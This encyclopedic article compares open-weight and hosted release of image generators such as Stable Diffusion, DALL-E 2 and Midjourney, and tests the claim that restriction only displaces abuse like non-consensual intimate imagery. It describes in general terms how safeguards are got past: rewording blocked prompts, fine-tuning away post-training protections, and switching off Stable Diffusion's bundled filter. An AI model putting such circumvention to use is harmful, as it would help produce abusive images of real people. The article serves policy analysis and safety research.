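# Open-weight and gated release of image generators, and whether restriction only moves abuse elsewhere

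## How image generators are released and what the displacement claim says

A text-to-image model is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. In 2022 these models became good enough to produce convincing photographs of things that never happened, and their developers split over how to release them. Stability AI let anyone download its model, Stable Diffusion. Midjourney keeps its model on its own servers, and people use it through a website or a chat application. A company that runs the model itself can refuse requests and close accounts. Critics of that approach argue that it does little to prevent abuse, because people who want a forbidden image get it somewhere else while everyone else puts up with the restrictions.

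Most of the dispute concerns sexual images. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) includes material altered with AI as well as material made with it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) uses the American legal definition of CSAM, which covers any depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Laws around the world already criminalise photographic images of this kind that reproduce a real child's likeness, but they vary in how they treat drawings and cartoons.

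### What a downloaded model consists of

Creţu and colleagues describe a text-to-image model as x = M(p, z), where the model M takes a prompt p and random noise z and returns an image x. The same prompt with different noise gives a different image. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, a denoising network uses those numbers to turn the noise into a compressed image, and an autoencoder expands that image into pixels.

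The weights are the numbers inside these parts. Training adjusts them on a very large set of captioned pictures until the model's output fits the captions. The weights store everything the model can draw, so anyone with the weights file and the code to run it can use the model without further contact with the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whatever the licence says.

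Being able to modify an open-weight model matters as much as being able to run it. A fine-tuned variant is a copy of the model, or a small add-on to it, that someone has trained further for a particular subject or style. Hobbyists make them for watercolour or for a favourite cartoon. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) find in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that variants are a major contributor to misuse, more so than the original models. They describe a supply chain in which developers publish a model, other people adapt it and upload the result, and application builders add a simple interface. As a result, the person who makes an abusive image may need no technical skill.

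A developer who regrets publishing a model's weights has few options. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases of text models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI switched everyone back to the earlier version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. In August 2024, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the company Runway removed the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. Other users put it back on the same site. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* page is an archival re-upload that mentions Runway's takedown, and its *Stable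 Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes another copy as a mirror of the withdrawn original.

Developers also cannot monitor how people use a model that runs on a home computer, because it sends nothing back to them. With a hosted service, every request passes through the developer's machines, which can log it.

### The range from closed to open

Several release arrangements fall between secrecy and full publication. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the systems of 2018 to 2022 into six levels. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still uses that scale as its starting point.

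| Level | What outsiders get | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement with selected samples | Google's Imagen in 2022 |
| Gradual or staged | More access at each step | OpenAI's text model GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own app or site | Midjourney; DALL-E 2 at launch |
| Cloud or API | Use from other software, through a programming interface | DALL-E 2 seven months later |
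| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's text model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The weights, training data, code and documentation | The text model BLOOM |

A developer's control over abuse changes most when it goes from offering a programming interface to letting people download the model. In a hosted service, meaning an app or a programming interface, the weights stay with the developer. Once people can download the weights, the developer can restrict use only through a licence. Stable Diffusion's licence forbade certain uses, but Solaiman notes that nobody can fully monitor what people do with a downloaded model, and a lawsuit takes time and money.

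Staged release is a separate level on this scale, although it describes a sequence and the other levels describe a state. The developer widens access in steps and checks for trouble between them, and the last step may or may not be open weights. This differs from gated access, which restricts who may use a model and on what terms. Users of a gated model must hold an account, pay, win approval or accept rules that the developer can enforce, and these restrictions can be permanent. OpenAI staged GPT-2 in 2019 by publishing four successively larger versions over nine months while it studied misuse. Stability AI also meant to stage Stable Diffusion, by offering a hosted version before the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

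The two can also be combined, for example when a developer gives weights only to approved researchers. Solaiman considers gating unreliable for anything downloadable, since one approved person can pass the file to others, though she grants that it still adds a barrier. Staging seems more useful as a step before open release. Kamachee and colleagues describe a sequence in which outsiders first query the model, then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, then receive some of its layers, so that the developer can watch for misuse and add safeguards while that is still possible. Few developers seem to do this. Kamachee and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular open-weight video generators and found no mention of staged deployment.

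Not everyone can run a model whose weights are published. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release, which makes a component available, from access, which depends on hardware, money, skill and a usable interface. Its example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large text model that needs at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors to run locally. Hardware is only a slight obstacle for the image models at the centre of the abuse debate. According to Creţu and colleagues, a Stable Diffusion 1.x model takes seconds to generate an image on a graphics processor and minutes on an ordinary processor.

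### The layers of protection

Companies that host a generator rarely depend on one safeguard. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes Runway's layered defences, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes a similar arrangement. The layers run from the training data to the customer's account.

In **data filtering**, the developer removes unwanted images from the training set before training, so that the model learns less about them. The effect is in the weights, so it remains when someone downloads the model. Researchers disagree about how much filtering achieves. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automated ways of finding pictures of children in training data. The best found 94 per cent, which would leave millions in a set of billions. They conclude that current filtering of child images gives limited protection to closed models and none to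 open-weight ones, because further training can restore what the filter removed. Kamachee and colleagues, writing about sexual content in general, still consider filtering a substantial barrier, since an abuser must first teach the model something it lacks. Creţu and colleagues ask whether a capable adversary can get past the filtering, while Kamachee and colleagues also consider how many people will make the effort.

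**Post-training safeguards** are further training that suppresses unwanted content inside the model itself. They are part of the downloaded file, but fine-tuning can remove them. Casper and colleagues, drawing mostly on language models, report that developers often claim resistance to thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, while the best defences examined by outside testers hold for several hundred training steps. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method for image models that withstood up to 2,500 steps and left the model able to learn harmless subjects. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes of computing and cost tens of dollars. They think it unclear whether the need to collect suitable training data adds much of an obstacle.

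**Checks on requests** are part of the service around the model. At OpenAI, a language model first checks whether a request breaks the rules. A separate monitor then checks the text and any uploaded images, and blocks generation if it finds a violation.

**Checks on outputs** come next, when the same monitor scans the finished image before the user sees it. Runway had to adapt this step for video that streams while the model is still generating it. Its system scans frames during the stream, in under half a second on average, and stops the stream if it finds prohibited content.

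Developers can no longer enforce either kind of check once they publish a model's weights. They can include a safety filter with the download, as Stability AI did in 2022, but the person running the software can switch it off.

**Account enforcement** responds to a user's behavior over time. Runway automatically suspends users who repeatedly break its rules. OpenAI says in *Combating online child sexual exploitation* that it compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known CSAM, runs a classifier to detect new material, and reports what it finds. When someone runs a downloaded model, there is no account to suspend and no operator to report the material.

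Creţu and colleagues treat a model as secure against a given abuser if t₁ + t₂Q exceeds some very long time, say twenty years, where t₁ is the time needed to modify the model, t₂ is the time to make and judge one image, and Q is the number of tries needed for a good chance of success. A hosted service can defend itself by making Q very large. Releasing the weights removes that defence, so security has to come from t₁. They suggest that modifying the model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch, but existing methods take less than an hour.

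### The displacement claim

Keeping weights private does not necessarily reduce abuse, because a person whom one service refuses can turn to another service or to an open-weight model. Displacement occurs when blocked abuse succeeds by another route. The displacement claim is that restricting image models moves abuse elsewhere and does little to reduce the total.

Stated in numbers, the claim becomes easier to test. Suppose people make N abusive attempts at a restricted service. Let b be the share that get past its filters, and let d be the share of the blocked attempts that go on to succeed elsewhere. Then bN attempts succeed on the spot, (1−b)N meet a refusal, and d(1−b)N of those succeed by another route. The total is

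N[b + (1−b)d],

and the share of attempts that the restriction prevents is

(1−b)(1−d).

In a hypothetical case with N = 1,000, b = 0.1 and d = 0.6, the filters miss 100 attempts and stop 900. Of those 900, 540 succeed elsewhere. Abuse totals 640 cases, and the restriction prevents 360, more than a third of the 1,000 attempts. Someone looking only at the other tools would see the 540 displaced cases and might conclude that the restriction had failed.

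The claim that restriction only shifts abuse therefore requires d to be close to 1. If d is 0.95 and b is still 0.1, the restriction prevents 45 cases in 1,000, which a defender of the claim could fairly call a small effect. If d is 0.3, it prevents 630. Better filters make less difference in this example. Halving b to 0.05 while d stays at 0.6 raises the number prevented from 360 to 380.

An "attempt" is one person's effort to obtain a particular image, however many requests it takes, so b is not the error rate that companies publish. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts written to provoke violations, and 1.09 per cent of them ended with a forbidden image on the screen for one version of the model and 1.41 per cent for the other. These are rates per prompt on a fixed test set, and OpenAI warns that they do not represent ordinary traffic. If each request succeeds with probability r,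 independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in n requests is 1 − (1−r)ⁿ, a formula that Creţu and colleagues use for the same purpose. With r at 1 per cent, a hundred requests would give a 63 per cent chance. Real requests are not independent, and a service that suspends accounts may not allow a hundred of them, which is one reason account enforcement affects b as much as the filters do.

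The share d depends on what other developers have released. Each capable, poorly safeguarded open-weight model gives blocked users an alternative, which can raise d for every hosted service. Kamachee and colleagues discuss a related claim, which they call "cat-out-of-the-bag", that once one company has published such a model, the next company's care is wasted. They reject it because friction (added effort, skill, cost or risk) deters many people even when a determined few get through. In the terms above, they expect d to stay well below 1. A related idea, marginal risk, is the harm a new release adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

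The formula holds N fixed, but N may change as well. People who would never have looked for a tool may try one that is a click away, and a service known for strict refusals may get fewer attempts. The formula also counts every success equally, whether the picture is crude or convincing.

Two weaker claims often accompany the displacement claim. The first is that filters are imperfect, which means only that b is above zero. This is true of every service that has published figures, but a filter that misses one attempt in ten can still prevent most abuse if few of the people it stops succeed elsewhere. The second is that filters burden legitimate users. The formula does not include this burden, which can be heavy even where d is zero. Solaiman points out that a technical filter may be unable to tell sexual content from other nudity, or consensual images from non-consensual ones. Filtering the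 training data can also impair legitimate uses. The models that Creţu and colleagues trained without most pictures of children also became worse at drawing playgrounds.

OpenAI has measured part of the burden for the image generator it launched in March 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) compares two settings on test data from outside testers. With checks on prompts and outputs alone, 4.5 per cent of results broke OpenAI's rules, and the system wrongly refused 5.9 per cent of permitted requests. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9 per cent and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 per cent. In Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described the launch policy as a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas towards preventing real-world harm. Whether the extra refusals are justified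 depends partly on d, since stopping a violation gains nothing if the same person gets the same image from another tool.

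## DALL-E 2 and Midjourney: access through a hosted service only

OpenAI had already faced this trade-off between missed violations and needless refusals in 2022, with DALL-E 2. The model could turn a short description into a near-photographic picture. OpenAI first offered it to a few hundred people under strict rules, then let in millions more over the following months and dropped some of the rules. Midjourney sells access to anyone who pays and accepts its terms. Neither company has let the public download its model.

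### From 23 testers to open sign-up

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL-E 2, a practice called red-teaming. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only, and OpenAI did so. OpenAI (2022) reports that the April preview included 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. Vox counted about 400 people, including OpenAI's employees and board members, and none of them could use the pictures commercially.

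Kamachee and colleagues recount that DALL-E 2 users had to register with a verified email address and state what they wanted the model for. Filters blocked explicit requests and the names of celebrities, another filter checked the finished images, and OpenAI could suspend an account for suspicious activity.

*DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains how OpenAI had also filtered the training data. OpenAI collected a few hundred violent or sexual images and a few hundred harmless ones, and trained classifiers (programs that sort images into categories) to tell them apart. People then labelled the doubtful cases, and staff searched the training data for pictures similar to those the classifiers tended to miss. They set the classifiers to remove some harmless pictures rather than risk keeping harmful ones, because it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget what it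 has learned.

The filters removed about 5 per cent of hundreds of millions of images, and most of the removed images broke no rule. They also removed more pictures of women than of men. The word "woman" became 14 per cent less frequent in the captions, and "man" 6 per cent. When OpenAI trained an earlier model on the filtered data and prompted it for a chief executive, it produced images of almost only men. OpenAI corrected for this by giving extra weight in training to the kinds of pictures the filters had thinned out, which reduced the change for both words to about 1 per cent. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company loosened its broad filters for the next model, partly because they had removed too many images of women.

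Access began to widen on 18 May, when Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. By then, users had made more than 3 million images. Of the images they had downloaded or shared publicly, fewer than 0.05 per cent were flagged as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of the flags, which works out at fewer than 15 violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images, and OpenAI deactivated the accounts responsible. The figure is low, but OpenAI had chosen most of these users itself, and the count excludes unflagged violations and images that nobody downloaded or shared.

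At this stage OpenAI had improved its text filters and its detection of violations, and it asked users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. It dropped that request in June. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces*, OpenAI now believed it could block attempts to depict public figures, so users could share realistic faces of people who did not exist.

The paid beta began on 20 July, when OpenAI started inviting a million people from the waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) sets out the terms. A user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month, and could buy another 115 for $15. One credit paid for one request. OpenAI listed these protections:

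- The service rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and requests for the likeness of public figures.
- Additional techniques kept the model from producing photorealistic faces of real individuals.
- OpenAI had made its filters for violent, adult and political content more accurate.
- It had removed the most explicit images from the training data.
- Automated systems and human staff monitored use.

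OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* says that preview users flagged sensitive and biased images, which helped the company design and test a fix for bias.

A hundred extra requests cost about $13, so the price did little to deter repeated attempts at a forbidden image. The risk of losing the account probably mattered more. Michigan Public's *Surreal or too real?* reports that the service warned users they could be suspended for repeatedly trying to break its rules. It also shows that rewording a request was enough to get around at least one rule. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, expected more of this once a million new people had access.

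In September OpenAI began letting DALL-E 2 users upload and edit photographs of real people, which it had previously banned. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports that OpenAI justified the change by citing new techniques for detecting and responding to misuse. Customers had complained that the company policed the service too strictly, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Expands DALL-E 2 Functionality with Facial Uploads* (2022), but OpenAI still prohibited using photographs without permission.

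OpenAI removed the waiting list later that month. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), and OpenAI said its filters had become better at rejecting sexual and violent content. On 3 November it released an API that let other companies build the model into their own products (*DALL·E API now available in public beta*, 2022), though the model still ran on OpenAI's servers. The staged release ended there, and OpenAI did not release the weights.

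OpenAI said it was expanding access slowly so that it could learn from real use before more people arrived. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told Vox that nobody can predict everything that users will do. He also said that some OpenAI researchers were eager to release DALL-E 2 because competitors were catching up. In its document on the model's risks, OpenAI conceded that the preview might lead others to invest more in similar technology. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore still contribute to displacement. By showing what is possible, it can encourage someone else to build a model with fewer protections, which blocked users can turn to.

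### How Midjourney controls access

For its first few years, Midjourney ran almost entirely inside Discord, a chat application. A user typed a request in a chat room, and the pictures appeared where everyone in the room could see them. Midjourney's *Plan Information* still describes the service as open by default, which means any picture may appear on its public pages. Customers who want to keep their work off those pages need Stealth mode, which comes only with the more expensive Pro and Mega plans. Free users and people on the cheaper plans therefore worked in public, and any of them could report a picture to a moderator.

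Midjourney also blocked requests that contained words on a list, which Holz called a stopgap. In March 2023, after fake photographs of Donald Trump's arrest spread across the internet, the company blocked the word "arrest" and banned the person who had made the pictures, but users soon got around the block by describing the scene in other ways (Griffin, 2023, *Midjourney*).

Midjourney stopped free trials in the same month. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Ends Free Trials After Fake AI Images go Viral* (2023) quotes Holz's announcement of 28 March, in which he blamed "extraordinary demand and trial abuse". Holz said the trouble was huge numbers of people opening throwaway accounts to get free images, and he told TechRadar (*Midjourney didn't flinch at fake Trump images*) that these accounts were bringing down the service for paying customers. Many readers thought "abuse" meant the fake photographs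 of Trump and of the Pope in a fashionable coat, but Griffin's account makes that unlikely, because the fakes seem to have come from version 5 of the model, which free users could not use. We can therefore infer little about Midjourney's attitude to deepfakes from the end of free trials, though charging everyone does make it more expensive to come back after a ban.

Free trials returned in August 2024, when Midjourney opened its website to everyone. VentureBeat's *Midjourney opens website to all users with 25 free AI image generations* reports the allowance, and Midjourney called it temporary in an announcement that Digital Trends reproduces. At the time, paid plans cost $10 to $120 a month. By June 2026, according to Midjourney's *Free Trials*, the company had again stopped offering free trials on Discord and the website, and only a limited trial remained in the niji·journey mobile app.

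In March 2024, as the American election approached, Midjourney began to block pictures of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. PBS's *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024) reports that Associated Press journalists confirmed the block by testing the service. Holz described it as temporary, according to Newser's *AI Image Generator Moves Against Fake Bidens, Trumps*. Midjourney's 2026 rules forbid images for political campaigns and images meant to influence an election, whoever appears in them, and do not name any politician.

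**Editing uploaded photographs** is the change that matters most for intimate imagery, because it lets a user start from a picture of a real person. Midjourney now offers this through its Editor, which has additional rules. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to have the necessary permission from anyone shown in a photograph they upload. The company promises "especially strict action" against anyone who tries to make sexualised images of real people, and users who try to break the rules with the Editor can lose their accounts without a refund. OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2022, when it allowed edits it had previously blocked and relied more on detecting misuse.

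The remaining rules, in Midjourney's *Community Guidelines*, ban nudity, sexualised imagery, gore, any sexualisation of minors, deception, and pictures of real people that someone could use to harass or defame them. They apply to private messages and Stealth mode as well as public rooms, and to attempts as well as finished pictures. The definition of adult content has hardly changed since April 2024. Midjourney allows each person only one account, forbids automated use and, with rare exceptions, offers no programming interface, so software cannot send thousands of requests through an approved channel. Moderators may warn, temporarily suspend or block users, and the company may ban anyone for any reason. ConductAtlas stored this version on its tracking page, *Midjourney Community Guidelines*, on 11 September 2026 and had recorded no change by 21 October.

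Midjourney has made its gated service easier to reach, but it has shown no sign of moving in stages towards open weights. It first offered access through Discord, then through a trial website for people who had already made a certain number of images, and then through a website for everyone. None of these steps gave users any part of the model. The company's 2026 terms and guidelines contain no plan to publish weights, and the terms forbid users to reverse-engineer the service.

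### Why Midjourney keeps its model closed

Holz does not appear to have explained in public why Midjourney does not release its weights. His public remarks are about what people may do with the service, and they suggest that he would rather not be a censor. "We just want to minimize drama," he wrote on Discord in 2022. When he blocked images of Biden and Trump two years later, he told users that political speech did not interest him and was not what Midjourney was for. He added that he did not want to spend all his time policing it, according to Nover's *Midjourney quiets down politics*. Blocking two names takes less work than judging each picture of them, which may be why a small company chose to do it.

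The commercial reasons are easier to document. Pillay (2025) writes in *David Holz* that Midjourney became profitable within a year of its founding in 2021, without investors, and reportedly made $300 million by 2024. More than 20 million people had used its products by August 2025. Its terms forbid customers from reselling access or using the service to develop a competing product. Companies with more than $1 million in annual revenue must take a Pro or Mega plan to own the images they make. The Open Terms Archive memo *Midjourney ceases free trials as it unveils subscription plans* records that Midjourney extended this requirement to those companies' employees at about the time it dropped free trials from its terms.

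Such terms are only worth having if customers must come to Midjourney for the pictures. Anyone who could download the model could stop paying, and a competitor could build on it. Midjourney would therefore probably keep its weights private even if nobody ever misused an image generator. The safeguards work the same way whatever the motive, but the company's business interests can affect which pictures it forbids.

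### What critics say the control costs

Overblocking is the refusal of harmless requests. In the summer of 2022, DALL-E 2's rules prohibited all pictures of real people, as well as ballot boxes and protests, which a newspaper illustrator might have good reason to draw. Refusals like these result from hosting the model, whereas gaps in the training data, such as DALL-E 2's shortage of images of women, would also affect users of an open-weight model.

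Midjourney's ban on pictures of China's president, Xi Jinping, drew the sharpest criticism. At the time, users could make images of Biden, Vladimir Putin and other world leaders. Holz said that political satire was not acceptable in China, and that access for people there was "more important than your ability to generate satire". Sarah McLaughlin of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free-speech group, criticized this reasoning in Techdirt's *Midjourney CEO Says 'Political Satire In China Is Pretty Not Okay'*. She objected mainly that a rule made to suit one government applied to users in every country, including the United States, and warned that other leaders would learn from the example. She also doubted that the ban helped Chinese users, some of whom might want to mock their own government. In late 2022, people in several Chinese cities had held up blank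 sheets of paper to protest against censorship and the country's pandemic rules.

Holz's argument has some force if the alternative was no access in China, since most pictures have nothing to do with politics. But it does not explain why the block had to apply in California. According to McLaughlin, Midjourney also kept its list of restricted terms secret, so users could not challenge a particular entry or know in advance what the company would refuse. She gives "Afghanistan" as one of the restricted words. This kind of ban is also a poor way to prevent abuse, because it stops satire that is lawful in most democracies and protects no one from intimate imagery.

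Critics also object to how Midjourney has treated people who exposed its weaknesses. Tim Boucher published evidence that the service produced nudity despite its rules, and Midjourney then banned him. The Daily Dot, a news site, opened an account to check his findings and got several realistic nude images from requests that the filters let through. Boucher said he would have accepted the ban if the company had also fixed the flaw. In his view, banning researchers who publicize flaws does not make a system safer.

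He was not the only one to lose an account after making a public point. Fortune (2023) reports that Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, made the pictures of Trump's arrest and believed Midjourney had banned him for them. Dataconomy's *Midjourney bans a video editor over deepfake-esque content* (2023) reports that Midjourney also banned a video editor named Brown, who had posted fake pictures of well-known politicians in May 2023 and complained that users could get round the safeguards. Both men had made deceptive-looking images of real people, so a ban was at least consistent with a policy against deception. Cases like these reach the press because the people involved have an audience. Outsiders have no way to measure how often Midjourney catches someone who makes an intimate picture of a classmate and tells nobody, and these cases are little help in estimating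 it.

Outsiders also know little about Midjourney's model. The *Midjourney Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models in December 2025, gave the company zero for disclosure on each of the first 30 indicators, which cover training data, computing power, energy use and the stages of development. Midjourney had published nothing on where its training images came from or how it processed them, so outsiders cannot find out whether it removed sexual images, or images of abuse, before training. The company may have a legal motive for saying little. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025 over pictures of their characters, and it argues that its training was fair use.

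A company can host a model without being as secretive as Midjourney. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2's weights private but still published a description of its data filter and the filter's side effects, along with a rate of confirmed violations. Academic researchers criticised OpenAI for keeping the dataset itself secret, but the comparison suggests that Midjourney could disclose far more without giving up control of its model. Midjourney's secrecy also weakens the case for gating, because the public has to trust that the restrictions do some good in exchange for the requests they block.

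### What the lack of reported abuse can show

In their history of sexual deepfakes, Kamachee and colleagues note that researchers got some sexual content past DALL-E 2's safeguards. However, they knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used it to make NCII of particular people in a way that could scale.

How much this silence proves depends on how likely it is that such abuse would have come to light. Let p be the probability, before looking, that people used DALL-E 2 in this way, and let m be the chance that nobody would have noticed if they did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability falls to

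pm / (pm + 1 − p).

Suppose the probability that abuse of this kind exists is one half before we search for it. If a search would miss it only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9 per cent. If a search would miss it eight times in ten, the probability falls only to 44 per cent, and we learn very little from finding nothing.

Large-scale abuse is hard to hide, because people who want such images trade advice in forums and people who sell them have to advertise. Researchers have found plenty of such advice and advertising for other models, so they would probably have come across a trade built on DALL-E 2. The finding is therefore decent evidence against large-scale abuse, but much weaker evidence about isolated cases. One person who got a single picture through the filters and kept it would leave almost no trace outside OpenAI's own records.

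It is also unclear why the abuse did not appear. For most of the preview, OpenAI admitted only people it had chosen and a small weekly intake from the waiting list. It did not let users upload photographs of real people until September 2022, and Stable Diffusion had been free to download since August. By the time DALL-E 2 opened to everyone, a person who wanted a sexual image of someone they knew could use Stable Diffusion and switch off its filter. DALL-E 2's filters may have discouraged such people, or they may never have tried to get past them, and the absence of abuse fits both explanations.

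The finding suggests that b in the displacement formula, the share of abusive attempts that succeed at the restricted service, was small for this kind of image. That counts against the view that a hosted service's safeguards are merely for show. The finding doesn't help estimate d, the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere. Estimating d would require knowing what people did after DALL-E 2 blocked their requests, and OpenAI's 2022 announcements cover only activity on its own service.

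## Stable Diffusion in 2022 and the case for open release

In August 2022, Stability AI, a London start-up run by the former hedge fund manager Emad Mostaque, published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model comparable to DALL-E 2. Anyone whom DALL-E 2 refused could then use Stable Diffusion instead. Mostaque and other supporters defended the release with several arguments. Only one concerns displacement, and they stated it more weakly than the claim that restriction only moves abuse elsewhere.

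### From a research preview to a public download

Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the development of Stable Diffusion, and Stability AI supplied the computing power. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* says the model trained for a month on a cluster of 4,000 processors, and that more than 10,000 testers then made 1.7 million images a day. DALL-E 2's users had made 3 million images in total by mid-May.

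Hugging Face stored the weights and first released them to researchers who had applied and been approved, just over a thousand of them according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022).

Somebody then posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August, about a week after the researchers got access, and records that 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with the model. Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate", in a TechCrunch report that Mind Matters (2022) quotes. The episode fits Solaiman's doubts about gating a downloadable file. The leak came only days before the planned publication, but after it Stability AI could no longer decide to withhold the weights from the public.

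The company published the weights on 22 August. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2022 that people were still asked to register and give a reason for the official download. They thought this mattered very little because the leaked copy was already in circulation.

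Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists two safeguards, a licence and a safety filter. The licence allowed commercial use and had to accompany every copy of the model. Stability AI later summarised its conditions for Congress as ruling out "unlawful, exploitative, or misleading use". The company told users that they were responsible for using the model ethically and legally.

The safety filter checked each finished image and was on by default. Stability AI said that it would remove images "that may not be desired by the model user", and that users could readily adjust it. That November, Mostaque also said the filter was there in case the model produced a picture the user did not like. It replaced blocked images with a photograph of the singer Rick Astley, and anyone could switch it off. A filter built for this purpose can spare users images they do not want to see, but it cannot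 protect other people from what users choose to make.

Stability AI released the model openly and also ran a gated version on its own servers, with stricter rules. Mostaque described the hosted version as "very safe for work" and said there was "obviously a different bar for a private implementation". Kamachee and colleagues found no public report that the company had tested the open version's ability to produce NCII before releasing it.

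### The training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on part of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned images. According to ActuIA, LAION-5B was 14 times larger than the previous largest open collection, LAION-400M, which was known to contain pornographic and racist material. LAION, the organisation that assembled both, took the images from the internet and warned that it could not entirely exclude harmful content, even with the collection's safe mode on.

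The developers trained mainly on a subset called LAION-Aesthetics, which they chose with a program that used early testers' ratings to predict how beautiful people would find a picture. Selecting for beauty does little to remove sexual images. Mostaque said that about two billion images went in and that the set was relatively unfiltered, with "some of the bad stuff removed". Kamachee and colleagues describe LAION-5B as weakly curated and report that it contained substantial sexual content as well as CSAM.

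OpenAI had filtered sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data. Stable Diffusion 1.x was trained on such images, so an abuser did not have to train it on nudity first. Stability AI filtered the data for the second version (Fortune, November 2022), but the first version stayed in circulation. In September 2024, policy adviser David Evan Harris complained to a Senate subcommittee that companies such as Hugging Face still had not taken down versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Axios, 2024).

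### The argument that abusers have other means

Mostaque came closest to claiming that restriction only moves abuse elsewhere in a November 2022 podcast interview, which Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque* transcribes. Asked whether holding models back on ethical grounds had any merit, he called the view valid but compared it to strict religious rules against anything that might lead to sin. "The bad guys already have the technology," he said, citing Russia, which he said had tens of thousands of the processors needed to build such models. He also said a free face-swapping program had been popular with developers for years.

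Mostaque's argument was about marginal risk. He thought the release of Stable Diffusion added little to what existing tools allowed, though he conceded that it might make fakes "a bit easier". This is a weaker claim than saying that restriction only moves abuse elsewhere. A government with its own computing cluster can build an image generator whatever Stability AI does, but that is not evidence of what a teenager will do after DALL-E 2 refuses a request. The face-swapping program is a better example because private individuals could use it, but Mostaque did not say that people turned to it after a refusal, or that they got what they wanted.

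Other supporters argued that if one company held back, another would build the model. A reader of Casper, Christoffersen and Yew's essay objected that if OpenAI did not work on image generators, "someone else will". Parmy Olson, a columnist who was uneasy about the release, thought the same of Stability AI. They may have been right, but that would not show that users refused by one tool go to another. Most refused users could give up even if another company would have built the model.

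Opponents of the release came closest to making the full displacement claim. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew wrote that "the weakest access link" determines how accessible a technology is. In reply to a reader, they added that if a developer makes a system safe and someone else copies it and publishes the copy, the safety measures "were not effective". In the displacement formula, they were treating d, the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere, as close to 1 once Stable Diffusion was available. They concluded that developers should hold back earlier, before there was anything to copy. An advocate of openness could use the same premise to argue that OpenAI's filters were pointless.

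The premise is probably too strong. The same essay says that even safeguards that people can get around may "meaningfully hinder abuses by adding friction", which is true only if some people give up. Casper and Yew later co-wrote the paper by Kamachee and colleagues, which rejects the idea that one unsafe release makes everyone else's precautions useless.

Using other means as a reason to publish Stable Diffusion is also circular, because a release can itself help make the displacement claim true. Before August 2022, the alternatives to DALL-E 2 were photo-editing software, which took skill, and older AI tools, which were unreliable or needed many pictures of the victim. Stable Diffusion was a much better alternative. In the earlier hypothetical case, a release that raised d from 0.3 to 0.6 would cut the cases a hosted service prevents per 1,000 attempts from 630 to 360, even if the service's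 filters stayed the same.

### The other arguments for openness

Mostaque also told Olson, whose column appeared in the Taipei Times, that the "instability and chaos" from fakes "was coming anyway". He expected people to learn that anyone could make a fake picture on a phone in one second, and to dismiss such pictures as "probably just created". In the podcast he compared this to herd immunity, and said that Stability AI would offer a $200,000 prize for software that detects deepfakes.

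Adaptation may well work against deception. A fake photograph of a politician does less damage if viewers are already suspicious, although, as Olson observed, genuine photographs then stop proving anything too. Adaptation works much less well against intimate imagery. A sexual picture of a student can humiliate her even if everyone in the school knows that a computer generated it, and that may be all the person who made it wanted. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew mention a journalist who received death threats and stopped writing for months after a fake sexual video of her spread online.

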